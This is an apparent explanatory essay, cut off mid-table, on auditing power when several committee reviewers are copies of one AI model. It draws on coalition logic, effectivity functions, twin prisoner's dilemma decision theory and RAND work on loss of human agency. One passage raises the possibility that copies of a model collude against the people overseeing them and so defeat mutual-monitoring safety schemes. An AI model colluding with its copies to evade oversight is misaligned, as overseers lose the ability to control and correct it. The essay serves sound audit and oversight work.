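# Copies of one AI model as coalitions in effectivity analysis

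## Effectivity functions, coalitions and copies of a model

An effectivity function lists, for each set of agents in a collective decision, the sets of outcomes those agents can force, whatever the other agents do. Game theorists introduced the idea in the early 1980s to study voting in committees, and auditors can use it to find out who holds power in a system where AI agents decide alongside people. The standard version assumes that every agent chooses independently. But in many systems, several agents may be copies of one AI model, which may act together without exchanging a message. Auditors then have to decide which groups of copies to treat as capable of joint action. There is no established audit standard for this decision, so they have to draw on coalition logic, voting theory, fault-tolerant computing and experiments on language models.

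For example, a committee of seven reviewers might vote on proposed changes to a company's software. Four of the reviewers are instances, or running copies, of one language model, A. The fifth is a version of A that has had further training, the sixth is an instance of an unrelated model, B, and the seventh is a human. Each reviewer approves or rejects a change, and it passes if at least five approve. An auditor wants to know which groups could pass a change, which could block one, and how many groups could do either without the human.

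### The effectivity formula

Voting theorists call a procedure like this a game form, which is a game without the players' preferences. Miller (2007), in *Power in Game Forms*, credits the concept to Allan Gibbard's 1973 work and argues that game forms represent voting procedures and constitutions better than games do. A game form has a list of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and an outcome rule that assigns one outcome to every combination of actions. The committee has seven agents with two actions each, so there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations of votes. The outcome rule assigns "pass" to every combination with five or more approvals and "fail" to the rest.

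The table doesn't include preferences, so it shows what a group could do but not whether its members would want to. A coalition here is any set of agents, even if they have never agreed on anything.

Now let C be a coalition, X a set of outcomes and o the outcome rule. C is effective for X if C has a joint action a such that, for every joint action b of the other agents, the outcome lies in X. With E(C) standing for the collection of all sets for which C is effective, the formula is:

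X ∈ E(C) if and only if ∃a ∀b: o(a, b) ∈ X

Because "there is" comes before "for every", C must choose its action without knowing what the others will do. Pauly (2001), in *Logic for Social Software*, distinguishes this notion, α-effectivity, from a weaker one, β-effectivity, under which the coalition may choose its action after learning what the others have chosen. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. Either player can win after seeing the other's coin, but neither has a choice that wins whatever the other shows. In the committee, a coalition that wants a change to pass can do no better than approve, whatever the others do, so the two notions give the same table.

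| Size of coalition | Number of coalitions | Can force approval | Can force rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 29 | no | no |
| 3 or 4 | 70 | no | yes |
| 5 to 7 | 29 | yes | yes |

Any five reviewers can pass a change by approving it, since the remaining two cannot undo five approvals. Three reviewers who reject a change leave at most four approvals, so they can stop a change but cannot pass one. An auditor who asks only who can pass a change could easily overlook the middle row. *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) similarly criticizes recent work in coalition logic for treating inability as the mere absence of ability. Wang reserves "full inability" for coalitions that can force neither a result nor its opposite. In the committee, that description fits the 29 smallest coalitions, while the 70 in the middle row can still block a change.

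Effectivity functions were first used to study committees. Moulin and Peleg (1982), in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, used them to describe the blocking power of coalitions when voters can cooperate. For each coalition and each set of outcomes, the function specifies whether the coalition can force the final outcome into that set. Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, built a formal language on effectivity functions called Coalition Logic, in which [C]φ means that coalition C can bring about a state where φ is true. Computer scientists have since used Coalition Logic and related languages to reason about systems of many software agents.

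### What a table of powers must satisfy

An auditor could write down a table that no procedure would produce. Pauly's playability conditions exclude such tables, and four of the five are close to common sense. Safety requires that every coalition can force at least the set of all outcomes, that is, that each coalition has some action open to it. Liveness requires that no coalition can force the empty set, because every combination of actions leads to some outcome. Outcome monotonicity means that a coalition able to force X can also force any set containing X. N-maximality means that the full set of agents can bring about X if the procedure itself does not rule X out.

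The remaining condition, superadditivity, governs what happens when coalitions join. Suppose that C and D have no member in common, that C can force X, and that D can force Y. Then C and D together can force both at once:

E(C ∪ D) contains X ∩ Y whenever E(C) contains X, E(D) contains Y, and C and D share no member

The proof for a game form is short. C has a joint action that keeps the outcome in X whatever D does, and D has one that keeps it in Y whatever C does. No agent belongs to both coalitions, so no agent faces conflicting instructions. The outcome rule assigns an outcome to every combination of actions, so it assigns one to these two together, and that outcome must lie in both X and Y. The underlying assumption is that separate coalitions can combine their choices freely, as Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini state in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*.

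Superadditivity implies little when the only outcomes are "pass" and "fail". Its effect is clearer if the auditor treats the full list of votes as the outcome, a more detailed description that the theory also permits. One copy of A can then force "this copy approves", and model B's instance can force "B rejects". By superadditivity, the two together can force both.

Two facts follow, and Wang proves each in a few lines. First, a coalition that can force X can still force it after gaining members, because the newcomers can force at least the set of all outcomes, and the intersection of that set with X is X. Second, if a coalition can force X, the agents outside it cannot force the complement of X, since the two groups together could then force the empty set, which liveness forbids. In the committee, passing a change takes five reviewers and blocking it takes three, so separate groups able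 to do each would need eight reviewers, more than the committee has. An auditor who finds that one group can pass a change and a separate group can block it has therefore made a mistake in either the table or the description of the procedure.

A coalition can have power that its members don't have separately. Pauly illustrates this with a pair of two-player games, which can be recast as two committees of two reviewers. In the first committee, a change passes only if both reviewers approve it, while in the second, every change fails however they vote. Each reviewer alone has the same power in both committees, which is to ensure that the change fails, but the two together can pass a change only in the first. Checking each agent's permissions one by one, a natural way to start an audit, would not reveal this difference.

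Pauly also claimed that the conditions are exact, so that every game form yields a playable table and every playable table comes from some game form. Goranko and colleagues showed that the second claim is false. Their counterexample has a single player, and its outcomes are the natural numbers. The player can force any infinite set, and the empty coalition can "force" any set that omits only finitely many numbers. This table meets all the conditions, but it cannot come from a game form. In a game form, the smallest set the empty coalition can force is the set of outcomes that can actually occur, and here there is no smallest set. Kroupa and Teheux (2014), in *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power*, restate the corrected theorem and attribute the problem to infinite outcome spaces. The committee has two outcomes, or 128 if the auditor records every vote, so Pauly's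 result still holds for practical purposes.

### The standard count for the committee

A coalition is decisive if it can force approval by itself, and minimal if no smaller part of it can. Any five of the seven reviewers suffice and no four do, so there are 21 minimal decisive coalitions, one for each way to choose five from seven. Each reviewer belongs to 15 of them. A blocking coalition, one that can prevent approval by itself, needs three members, and there are 35 ways to choose three from seven.

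Among the six AI reviewers, the auditor finds six minimal decisive coalitions, each leaving out a different reviewer. The AI reviewers can therefore pass a change over the human's objection even when one of them sides with the human. If model B is left out, the coalition consists of the four copies of A and the fine-tuned version. The human needs at least two allies to stop a change.

Counting a coalition's members works here only because every vote has the same weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) gives a real case where it would mislead. Under the Treaty of Rome, France, Germany and Italy each had four votes in the Council of the European Economic Community, Belgium and the Netherlands each had two, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the Commission needed twelve votes to pass. Luxembourg had no power over these proposals because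 every other country had an even number of votes, so no coalition of the others could have exactly eleven and need Luxembourg's vote.

Some auditors may prefer a single number per agent. Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues, in *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, argue that anyone who wants to audit and control systems of AI agents needs ways to map what each agent can do, and they test several measures on small workflows. Two of the measures come from voting theory. The Banzhaf index counts the coalitions that an agent turns from losing to winning by joining. The Shapley–Shubik index is the probability that an agent makes the coalition win by joining it, when the agents join in random order. In a three-step workflow where only one agent could carry out the last step, both indices assigned all the power to that agent, although the other two could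 do everything else. The indices can therefore be used where there is no formal vote. For the seven reviewers, however, they add nothing to the count, because every reviewer, including the human, has a Banzhaf score of 15 and a Shapley–Shubik score of one seventh.

### Decisive coalitions as a measure of human agency

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) apply the same objects to AI policy in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research institution RAND. They model the loss of human control as a change in who belongs to decisive coalitions, and propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the smallest one, and who belongs to it.

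The committee has 21 minimal decisive coalitions, each with five members. Every reviewer belongs to 15 of them, so 15 coalitions include the human and 6 do not.

Moon and Boudreaux put more emphasis on the trend than on any single reading, and the committee example supports them. Suppose the committee began with seven humans and AI reviewers replaced them one at a time, under the same five-vote rule. There would always be 21 minimal decisive coalitions of five members each, so two of the three metrics would not change. Of these coalitions, the number that are all human would fall from 21 to 6 to 1, then reach zero with the third replacement. The number that are all AI would stay at zero for four replacements, then rise to 1, 6 and 21. Someone who tracked only coalitions with an AI majority, or only those with no humans, would see no change for some time and then a rapid increase. Moon and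 Boudreaux say their metrics can detect nonlinear acceleration, and in this case the composition metric does so.

They describe three ways in which AI reduces human agency. Humans may lose their places in decisions, AI systems may gain decision-making power, or AI systems may shape which options reach the humans. Replacing one reviewer with another combines the first two. Control over the agenda is harder to detect from a table of votes. If an AI system drafted the changes and discarded some of them before the committee met, the seven reviewers would still have 21 minimal decisive coalitions, 6 of them without the human. To capture the drafter's power, the auditor would have to add it to the game form as an eighth agent whose action is choosing what to submit.

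Moon and Boudreaux define the formal end state of the process as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. A committee where one reviewer's vote settled every change would be in this state, and the seven reviewers are far from it on the standard count. The recommendations include minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes domains. If the minimum were one human, the committee would fail because of its 6 coalitions of AI reviewers alone. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says that the researchers are now developing "agency audits" for governments and companies. All these metrics rely on a count of agents, and so on a prior decision about what counts as one agent.

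### What makes two reviewers copies

A language model is a neural network that reads and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers that the developer sets through training and stores in files. To run the model, an operator loads the weights onto a computer and supplies a prompt, which contains the instructions and the material to work on. Each running copy of the model is called an instance, and has its own prompt, its own context (everything it has read and written so far in the task) and its own tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. An instance that can pursue a long and complex series of actions towards a goal by itself is an AI agent in the sense of *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*.

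The operator can run more than one instance of a model. The four copies of A on the committee use identical weights. They may also have identical prompts, or the operator may have told one to look for security flaws and another to check the documentation. The fifth reviewer is a fine-tuned version of A. A developer continued training A's weights on additional examples, so its weights differ from A's. Models and instances that descend from the same trained weights form a lineage, and lineage A holds five of the seven seats, the number needed to pass a change.

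Copies of a model can vote differently even though they share the same weights. Copies with different prompts may attend to different things, and most systems add some randomness to the choice of each word, so even copies with the same prompt can reach different verdicts. An auditor who sees copies vote the same way also needs to ask why.

The simplest explanation is that they acted alike without coordinating. If a change would delete a company's payment records by mistake, all seven reviewers, including the human, may reject it without considering what the others will do. Copies of one model have an additional reason to agree, because they tend to interpret the same evidence in the same way and make the same errors.

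To coordinate without messages, each agent must also choose its action based on what it expects the others to do. Suppose two rival changes are equally good, each reviewer can approve only one, and the reviewers cannot contact each other. They can still give one change five approvals if each picks the change with the lower number, expecting the others to do the same. *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* studies joint ability for pairs of players in this kind of situation, and presents the work as part of the Coalition Logic tradition.

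To communicate, reviewers need a channel, such as a comment field or a shared file, through which one writes to another and the recipient votes accordingly. This is the easiest of the three cases for an auditor to investigate because messages leave traces in logs, and the operator can close the channel. Checking logs and closing channels do little against reviewers that coordinate through expectations alone.

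The effectivity formula does not distinguish these cases. It requires that a suitable joint action exist, but does not address how the members would choose it. This omission is fairly harmless for an ordinary vote on one change, because five reviewers can force approval only if they all approve, so a common aim is enough. With two rival changes there are two such joint actions, and a coalition that has the power to force approval under the formula may fail to settle on either.

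All 21 of the committee's minimal decisive coalitions therefore have the same standing. One contains the human, model B, the fine-tuned version and two copies of A. Another contains the fine-tuned version and all four copies, five reviewers with a common origin and possibly a common prompt. The formula also assumes that the four copies can produce all 16 combinations of four votes. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (2026) drops this independence assumption, and without it superadditivity can fail. The standard count ignores whether one copy's vote can in fact vary while the other copies' votes stay fixed, so the auditor would still get 21, 35 and 6 if instances of four unrelated models replaced the four copies.

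## Find where the model assumes independent agents and rewrite it

The effectivity function already has a row for every subset of the agents, including every group of copies, so seven reviewers give 2⁷ = 128 rows. One row covers the four copies of A, another covers those four and the fine-tuned version, and 26 rows in all cover groups of two or more reviewers from lineage A. An auditor worried about copies therefore doesn't need to add any coalitions. But the audit may still treat copies as independent at four points: when the auditor drops coalitions that have no channel or contract, when the model allows any two separate actions to occur together, when it allows outsiders to reply freely, and when someone treats the votes as statistically independent. No published standard lists these points; they come from reading the definitions step by step.

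### Four places where independence enters

An effectivity function covers every coalition, but an auditor might shorten the 128-row table by keeping only groups whose members could have made a plan, such as those with a shared chat or a contract. If the seven reviewers have no way to contact each other, this filter removes all 120 groups of two or more and leaves the seven single reviewers and the empty coalition. None of these eight can force approval, so the auditor would conclude that nobody can pass a change, even though the committee may pass several a day. A group can have enough votes whether or not its members can coordinate, so the auditor should keep all 128 rows and record any evidence of joint action next to them.

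The outcome rule also assumes independence. The standard rule covers every combination of actions, so one reviewer's approval can always occur together with another's rejection, and superadditivity depends on this. If two copies of A receive the same prompt and run without randomness, the same weights applied to the same text give the same answer. Before the vote, the auditor can't rule out that the first copy will approve, or that the second will reject, but can rule out that both will happen. The two copies have tied actions, so a model that allows all four combinations of their votes includes two that never occur.

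The effectivity formula also assumes that the agents outside the coalition can reply with any joint action. If one copy is inside the coalition and an identical copy is outside, some of these replies are impossible. When one copy of A approves a change, the standard formula considers all 2⁶ = 64 combinations of the other six votes. If the four copies always vote the same way, the other three approve as well, and only the fine-tuned version, model B and the human can still vote either way. That leaves 2³ = 8 replies, and the rewritten formula should consider only these.

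Statistical independence matters only when the auditor turns the table into probabilities. For example, if each of the other six reviewers tossed a fair coin, exactly four would approve in 15 of the 64 combinations, so the Banzhaf score of 15 would give the seventh reviewer a 15/64 chance, or about 23 percent, of settling the outcome. Copies don't vote like separate coins, but statistical dependence is weaker than a tie. Two copies that agree on 99 changes out of 100 can still split on the last one, so every combination of votes remains possible and superadditivity still holds. An exact tie rules out independence whenever each copy has some chance of approving and some chance of rejecting, because independence would then give a split vote a probability above zero, while the tie makes it impossible. Partly correlated copies therefore need a probability model of voting, while exactly tied copies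 need a different model of which actions are possible.

### General concurrent game frames

Logicians have already built such a model for other reasons. In *A minimal coalition logic*, Li and Ju (2024) argue that the models behind Coalition Logic rest on three assumptions that are too strong in general: seriality (every coalition always has an available joint action), independence of agents, and determinism (once every agent has acted, only one outcome is possible). Their general concurrent game models require none of the three. In *Seven kinds of equivalent models for generalized coalition logics*, Chen and Ju (2025) trace doubts about independence to earlier work on agency by Sergot and by Royakkers and Hughes.

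A general concurrent game frame consists of a set of states, a set of agents, a set of actions and an outcome function. A profile is a choice of one action for every agent. In each state s, the outcome function assigns to each profile p a set of possible next states, out(s, p). This set may be empty, which means that the profile cannot occur. The rest follows from this function. For a coalition C with a joint action a:

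out(C, s, a) = the union of out(s, p) over all profiles p that contain a

a is available to C in state s if and only if out(C, s, a) is not empty

With av(C, s) standing for the set of joint actions available to C in s, the frame is independent if the following holds for every state s and all coalitions C and D that share no member:

if a ∈ av(C, s) and b ∈ av(D, s), then a ∪ b ∈ av(C ∪ D, s)

Here a ∪ b is the joint action in which the members of C follow a and the members of D follow b. Li and Ju show that dropping the condition weakens one quantifier, so that any available action of a coalition can be combined with at least one available action of the remaining agents, rather than with every one as in the standard models. A coalition C can force X if it has an available joint action a for which out(C, s, a) lies inside X. Impossible profiles have no outcomes, so they add nothing to out(C,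 s, a), and the coalition no longer has to succeed against replies that cannot happen. This definition corrects both the outcome rule and the treatment of outsiders' replies.

The examples in this literature are physical. Two people are in a room with one chair, and either can sit but not both. Two people want to go through a doorway too narrow for both at once. In another example, Adam and Bob are shut in a laboratory with one gas mask and a damaged container that may leak toxic gas. Each can make sure that he survives by putting on the mask, but together they cannot make sure that both survive. Superadditivity would imply that they can. In a second version, the laboratory has two masks, so they can make sure that both survive.

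None of these examples involves copies of a program, so applying the frames to AI instances is an inference. The mathematics carries over because a frame lists only which profiles can occur, not why the others cannot. The reasons are different, though. Adam removes an option that Bob had a moment earlier by taking the mask, whereas one copy of A has no effect on the other copies when it approves a change. They approve because they have the same weights and prompt.

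One objection to the chair example is that both people can try to sit at the same time, so if the model lists attempts as the actions, every combination is possible and independence returns. Li and Ju reply that every joint action would then be available, which makes availability trivial, even though it makes sense to say that two people cannot both sit on one chair. They add that the result of two people trying to sit is hard to treat as a single definite outcome. But in a companion paper, *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism* (2024), they accept that independence holds for attempts, and for games such as rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, where the players' actions do not interfere.

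By that standard an ordinary committee is independent too, since one reviewer's vote never stops another from voting. But listing attempts doesn't make the copies independent. Two people can both try to sit in the same chair because the conflict arises only after the attempt. Identical copies are linked before the attempt, so if one tries to approve, the other does too.

### What stays true without independence

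Without independence, an auditor needs to know which tables of powers are still possible. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames*, which the logicians Zixuan Chen, Fengkui Ju and Thomas Ågotnes released in July 2026, contains an exact answer for any finite number of agents. For the powers in an effectivity function, four conditions are enough:

- No coalition can force the empty set.
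- A coalition keeps all its powers when it gains members.
- If the empty coalition can force anything, there is one smallest set that it can force, which is the set of outcomes that can occur.
- Every set that a coalition can force contains a set of possible outcomes that it can also force.

As before, a coalition that can force X can also force any set that contains X. Every general concurrent game frame produces a table that meets these conditions, and every table that meets them comes from some frame. Superadditivity is an extra condition that frames with independent agents always satisfy, but other frames may not. The paper credits Shi and Wang with a related 2024 result for frames that are serial and deterministic. An ordinary committee vote is both, since every reviewer has a vote to cast and each combination of votes gives one result.

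The theorem guarantees that some frame produces the table, but that frame may need infinitely many actions, even when there are only finitely many outcomes. In an audit, a table that passes the four tests might therefore not describe a committee whose members can only approve or reject.

In the standard model, two facts about coalitions followed from superadditivity, and only one of them still holds. A coalition still keeps its powers when it gains members, but the proof is different. Suppose C can force X with an available action a, and D contains C. Since a is available, some possible profile contains it. If the members of D each play their part in that profile, every outcome that remains possible was already possible under a alone, so it lies in X.

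In the standard model, agents outside a coalition can never force the opposite of what the coalition can force, so a table that breaks this rule must contain a mistake. The rule can fail when agents' actions are tied, so such a table may be correct. The auditor then has to find out whether the table is wrong or the agents are tied. If C can force approval with a and D can force rejection with b, then a and b can never occur together. The auditor can search past votes for that combination, and a single case under the same conditions shows that the agents are not tied and the table is wrong.

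Satisfying superadditivity doesn't show that the agents are independent, because a table can satisfy it even if some actions are tied. Suppose a human makes every decision alone and two AI copies only give advice. Even if the copies always give the same advice, the table is the same as it would be for two independent advisers, because the advice has no effect on the outcome. Li and Ju note more generally that their formula for superadditivity does not pick out exactly the frames with independent agents.

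Even when every agent matters, an effectivity function has another gap. It contains what a coalition can guarantee but omits what the coalition's choice leaves open to others. *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) illustrates this with two robots that control a warehouse gate. Robot a can open the gate, close it, or delegate the decision to robot b. In one version, delegation works. In the other it is broken, and delegating closes the gate. Each coalition can force the same sets of outcomes in both versions. The paper distinguishes the versions by their actual powers, which are the exact sets of outcomes that a coalition's actions leave possible. Robot a has an actual power containing both "open" and "closed" only when delegation works. An auditor who wants to know whether an AI system can hand a decision back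 to a human needs this finer description.

Actual powers also show how two committees can have the same effectivity function even though only one has independent agents. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* gives an example with three agents and two outcomes, in which no agent can settle the outcome alone and any two can settle it either way. Three independent voters under majority rule have the same effectivity function, but two of them can split and leave the decision to the third. No pair in the example can do this, because every joint action available to a pair settles the outcome. The paper proves that independent agents could never produce this pattern. It is an open problem whether any condition on actual powers alone can identify independence among three or more agents, since these powers do not record which individual actions make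 up each combination. An auditor therefore cannot establish independence from an effectivity function and has to examine the combinations of actions.

### Three voters, two of them tied

A smaller committee shows what a tie does. Three voters decide on a change by majority rule. Voters 1 and 2 are copies of one model with the same prompt and no randomness, and voter 3 is a human. Independent voters could produce eight combinations of votes. The tie rules out the four in which voters 1 and 2 differ, and leaves these:

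| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | approve | approve | pass |
| approve | approve | reject | pass |
| reject | reject | approve | fail |
| reject | reject | reject | fail |

The change passes in both rows where voter 1 approves, so voter 1 alone is effective for approval under the definition for general frames. The change fails in both rows where voter 2 rejects, so voter 2 alone is effective for rejection. Superadditivity would then require that the two of them together could make the change both pass and fail, which is impossible, so superadditivity fails. The two effectiveness claims don't contradict each other, because no row has voter 1 approving and voter 2 rejecting.

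Voter 3, the human, has no influence. Whether voter 3 approves or rejects, the change passes in one row and fails in another. If the voters were independent, the human would decide the result whenever the other two split, which happens in four of the eight combinations. Those four never occur here because the other two always vote the same way. The human's vote still has the same weight as everyone else's, so checking only the voting rule would not reveal the problem.

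The minimal decisive coalitions change as well. When the voters are independent, there are three, the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and the human belongs to two of them. The tie leaves only {1} and {2}, neither of which includes the human. Although the table shows that voters 1 and 2 can each pass a change alone, they don't hold separate powers, because neither can ever use this power against the other.

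### Evidence or control

The definition gives voter 1 the power to force approval, even though voter 1 casts only one of three votes and can't affect voter 2. This is because Li and Ju count a state as an outcome of an action if it is a possible next state in which the agent has just performed that action. So the entry for voter 1 means that the change passes whenever voter 1 approves. That would be true if voter 1 controlled voter 2, but it is also true if voter 1's vote is only evidence of how voter 2 will vote. Li and Ju also allow an action to be available to a coalition that doesn't know about it, so voter 1 has this power even if nothing in its prompt mentions a copy.

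Philosophers have argued about this difference since the 1970s, often using the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the twin version, the other player is an exact copy. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) connected the dilemma with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a box only if it predicted that the player would turn down an extra thousand. Lewis argued that the problem doesn't need a predictor. Any process that could serve as a prediction will do, and the best one is to make a replica of the player and see what it chooses. The other prisoner can serve as this replica.

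Hofstadter (1985) concluded that players in such a symmetrical position should cooperate. If each knows that the others will reason the same way and reach the same answer, each can choose as if for everyone. The online essay *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the argument in terms close to those of a game frame. If the players are exact replicas, one cannot cooperate while the other defects, so only two outcomes remain, and mutual cooperation is the better one. In the three-voter committee, the tie between voters 1 and 2 likewise rules out the combinations in which they vote differently.

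Leslie (1991) went further and described a person whose exact double lives in another half of the universe. If the person throws a stone, so does the double. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" the double's throw and wrote that, though not true causation, it is "just as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done". He noted that Lewis did not accept this conclusion. An effectivity function lists what each coalition can guarantee, so on Leslie's view the entry for voter 1 is a real power.

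Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes, gives the opposite answer. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the calculation for two deterministic agents that know they are identical. To evaluate one agent's action, the theory changes that action while holding fixed the probability that the other agent cooperates. Defecting then rates higher than cooperating. The paper questions whether this method finds the best action, since it considers combinations of actions that two identical agents could never produce.

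*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates the competing views into three calculations. The first conditions on an action, working out what else is likely to be true if the agent acts this way. The second intervenes on the action, setting it from outside while everything that led up to it stays the same. The third intervenes on the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, conditioning on the action favours cooperation, and intervening on it favours defection. Intervening on the policy favours cooperation if the change reaches both twins.

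An auditor can apply all three to the three-voter committee. Suppose the model behind voters 1 and 2 approves half of all changes, and the human independently approves half. A change passes exactly when the model approves it, so half of all changes pass.

| What the auditor does | Chance that a change passes |
|---|---|
| Takes the votes as they come | 1/2 |
| Selects the cases where voter 1 approved | 1 |
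| Overwrites voter 1's vote with an approval | 3/4 |
| Alters the shared model so that it approves | 1 |

When the auditor overwrites voter 1's vote with an approval, the model still determines voter 2's vote. The change then fails only if voter 2 and the human both reject it, which has a probability of 1/4. So voter 1's vote alone raises the chance of approval from 1/2 to 3/4. The rest of the increase in the selected cases comes from voter 2, which approves for the same reason as voter 1.

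Overwriting the vote also allows a combination that the tied frame excludes, in which voter 1 approves and voter 2 rejects. So the tied frame describes the committee only as long as nobody interferes with an individual copy. Taking over one copy's output gives an attacker one vote, but altering the shared weights gives them two, which is enough to decide every outcome.

For human twins, changing both policies at once is rather abstract. MacDermott and colleagues therefore distinguish a physical intervention, which changes how the source code turns out in one agent only, from a "logical" one, which changes how it turns out everywhere. With AI models, an operator can do both by ordinary means. Editing one running copy's prompt affects that copy, and replacing the weights file that all copies start from affects them all. An auditor can see that the shared file controls both votes, and that neither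 vote controls the other, without settling the philosophical dispute.

The dispute still matters for predicting what the copies will do. MacDermott and colleagues point out that some safety proposals rely on AI agents policing each other, assuming that each will act against the rest. Agents that reason as Hofstadter recommends might instead cooperate with their copies and collude against the people overseeing them. Finding out whether a given model reasons this way requires empirical evidence, since an effectivity function doesn't include that information.

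### Instances or the shared policy as players

The auditor can keep the instances as players, allow all combinations of votes, and separately list the groups that may act together. Alternatively, the auditor can make the shared policy the player. In the three-voter example, a single player P that casts two votes would replace voters 1 and 2. The table compares both approaches with the tied frame, in which the instances are players but cannot vote differently.

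| | Instances, votes free | Instances, votes tied | Shared policy as player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | P, 3 |
| Possible combinations | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Minimal decisive coalitions | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | {1}, {2} | {P} |
| Number that include the human | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Superadditivity | holds | fails | holds |

The tied frame helps find the problem, but it is a poor basis for a count because it lists one source of power twice. This affects measures built on decisive coalitions, such as Moon and Boudreaux's end state of a single minimal coalition. With the policy as player, the three-voter committee has reached this state because {P} decides everything. In the tied frame, the same votes lead to the same results, but there are two minimal coalitions, so the committee has not reached it. Anyone who reports such a measure should also report how they chose the players.

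Keeping instances as players lets the auditor check each row of the table against records, because logs, permissions and tools belong to individual instances. The model can also represent an attack on a single copy. Superadditivity holds, so it is again a sign of a mistake if the table lets one group pass a change and a separate group block it. The listed groups can overlap. On the seven-reviewer committee, the list might contain the four copies of A, the same four with the fine-tuned version, and a group that includes model B because its members all read the same data source. If new evidence shows that one of these groups doesn't act together, the auditor can delete it from the list without changing the table.

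The drawback is that the table itself doesn't reflect the tie between voters 1 and 2. For the three voters, it still shows the human in two of the three minimal decisive coalitions. One of these is {1, 3}, whose power matters only when voter 2 votes against voter 1, and that never happens. A reader who looks at the counts and skips the list of groups would think the human has some influence.

Treating the policy P as the player makes the vote counts reflect the link between the copies. P has two of the three votes and decides everything, so the human's vote can never change the result, like Luxembourg's under the Treaty of Rome. This version also works for questions about the developer, or anyone else who can alter the weights or a shared prompt, because such a change affects all the copies together. Superadditivity holds again because P and the human can act in any combination.

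But an auditor who merges players must assign each instance to exactly one player. The fine-tuned version of A has to count as either part of the policy or separate from it, even though its weights are a modified version of A's. The merged model also cannot represent an attack on only one copy, because P always casts both votes the same way.

Strategy Logic, a relative of Coalition Logic, makes it possible to keep the instances visible and still give them one policy. *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011) separates two steps that Coalition Logic combines: stating that a strategy exists, and assigning it to an agent. Several agents can then follow the same strategy. With (1, x) meaning that voter 1 follows strategy x, the claim that the shared policy can pass a change is:

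∃x ∀y: (1, x) (2, x) (3, y) pass

It means that there is a strategy x such that, whatever strategy y the human follows, the change passes if voters 1 and 2 both follow x. Under majority rule this is true. The claim that voter 1 can pass a change alone gives each voter a separate strategy:

∃x ∀y ∀z: (1, x) (2, y) (3, z) pass

This is false, since voters 2 and 3 may both reject. The two formulas express the difference between the power of the policy and the power of the instance for the same three voters. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) uses a more recent version of the logic and formally defines the "sharing players" of a strategy as the set of agents associated with it in a formula.

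According to *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014), agents with limited information can share a strategy only if they have the same actions and the same observations. The reviewers all have the same two actions, but copies with different prompts have different observations. A policy maps observations to actions, so copies that share a policy can still vote differently if their prompts differ. If all four copies of A have the same prompt, deterministic policies can produce only 2 of the 16 combinations of their votes. If two copies are told to look for security flaws and two to check the documentation, deterministic policies can produce 4. With four different prompts, they can in theory produce all 16, so sharing a policy no longer restricts the votes. The merged player then appears more flexible than any single copy, but this doesn't show that the real model could produce every combination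 on purpose.

Randomness has a similar effect. MacDermott and colleagues usually assume that policies are deterministic, and note that an agent with a random policy can be modelled as one that observes a source of randomness before it decides. If each copy draws its own random numbers, the copies have different observations even with identical prompts, and they can vote differently. If the operator gives them all the same random seed, their votes are linked again. An auditor who considers merging copies into one player should therefore compare their prompts, contexts, tools and random settings as well as their weights.

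Exact ties require so many things to match that, for most committees, the better default is to treat each instance as a player and list the groups that may act jointly. Treating the shared policy as the player is better when the copies receive identical input and run without separate randomness, or when the question is about someone who controls the weights. This recommendation is inferred from the logic and from decision theory, and nobody has tested it in audits. An auditor can also work out the answer both ways, since the choice of players affects only some questions. On the three-voter committee, the AI voters can pass a change over the human's objection in either version. Whether the human's vote can ever change the result depends on the version, so the auditor needs evidence about how closely the two copies are tied to answer that question.

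## List the common causes that could move several agents at once

An auditor who treats each instance as a separate player needs a list of groups that may act together. To build it, the auditor first lists the common causes, which are things that can change the behaviour of several agents at once, such as a shared weights file or prompt. The auditor then makes a table with a row for each cause and a column for each agent, and marks every agent that each cause can affect. If a row has two or more marks, the marked agents are a candidate for an implicit coalition, a group that can act jointly because of a common cause, without exchanging messages.

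The closest published advice is in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Australia's industry department commissioned from the Gradient Institute. The report uses the term "model monoculture" for systems whose agents share a base model, training heritage or prompt. Such systems are prone to false consensus, where agents agree on a wrong conclusion and their agreement looks like confirmation. The report advises organisations to audit which agents share a base model, fine-tuning data or prompting strategy. A full table of causes also needs data sources, memory and the people who control them, but this extension is an inference from the report's advice, not an established audit method.

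### Seven causes and where to find them

| Common cause | How it could produce joint action without messages | Where an auditor can look |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Copies respond to the same material in similar ways | Model name and version in request logs, or a comparison of the weights files |
| Fine-tuning or distillation from the same model | Descendants keep some of the parent's habits | Model documentation, training records, provenance tests |
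| Same developer or training data | Models learn the same mistakes from the same material | Developers' documentation, comparison of wrong answers |
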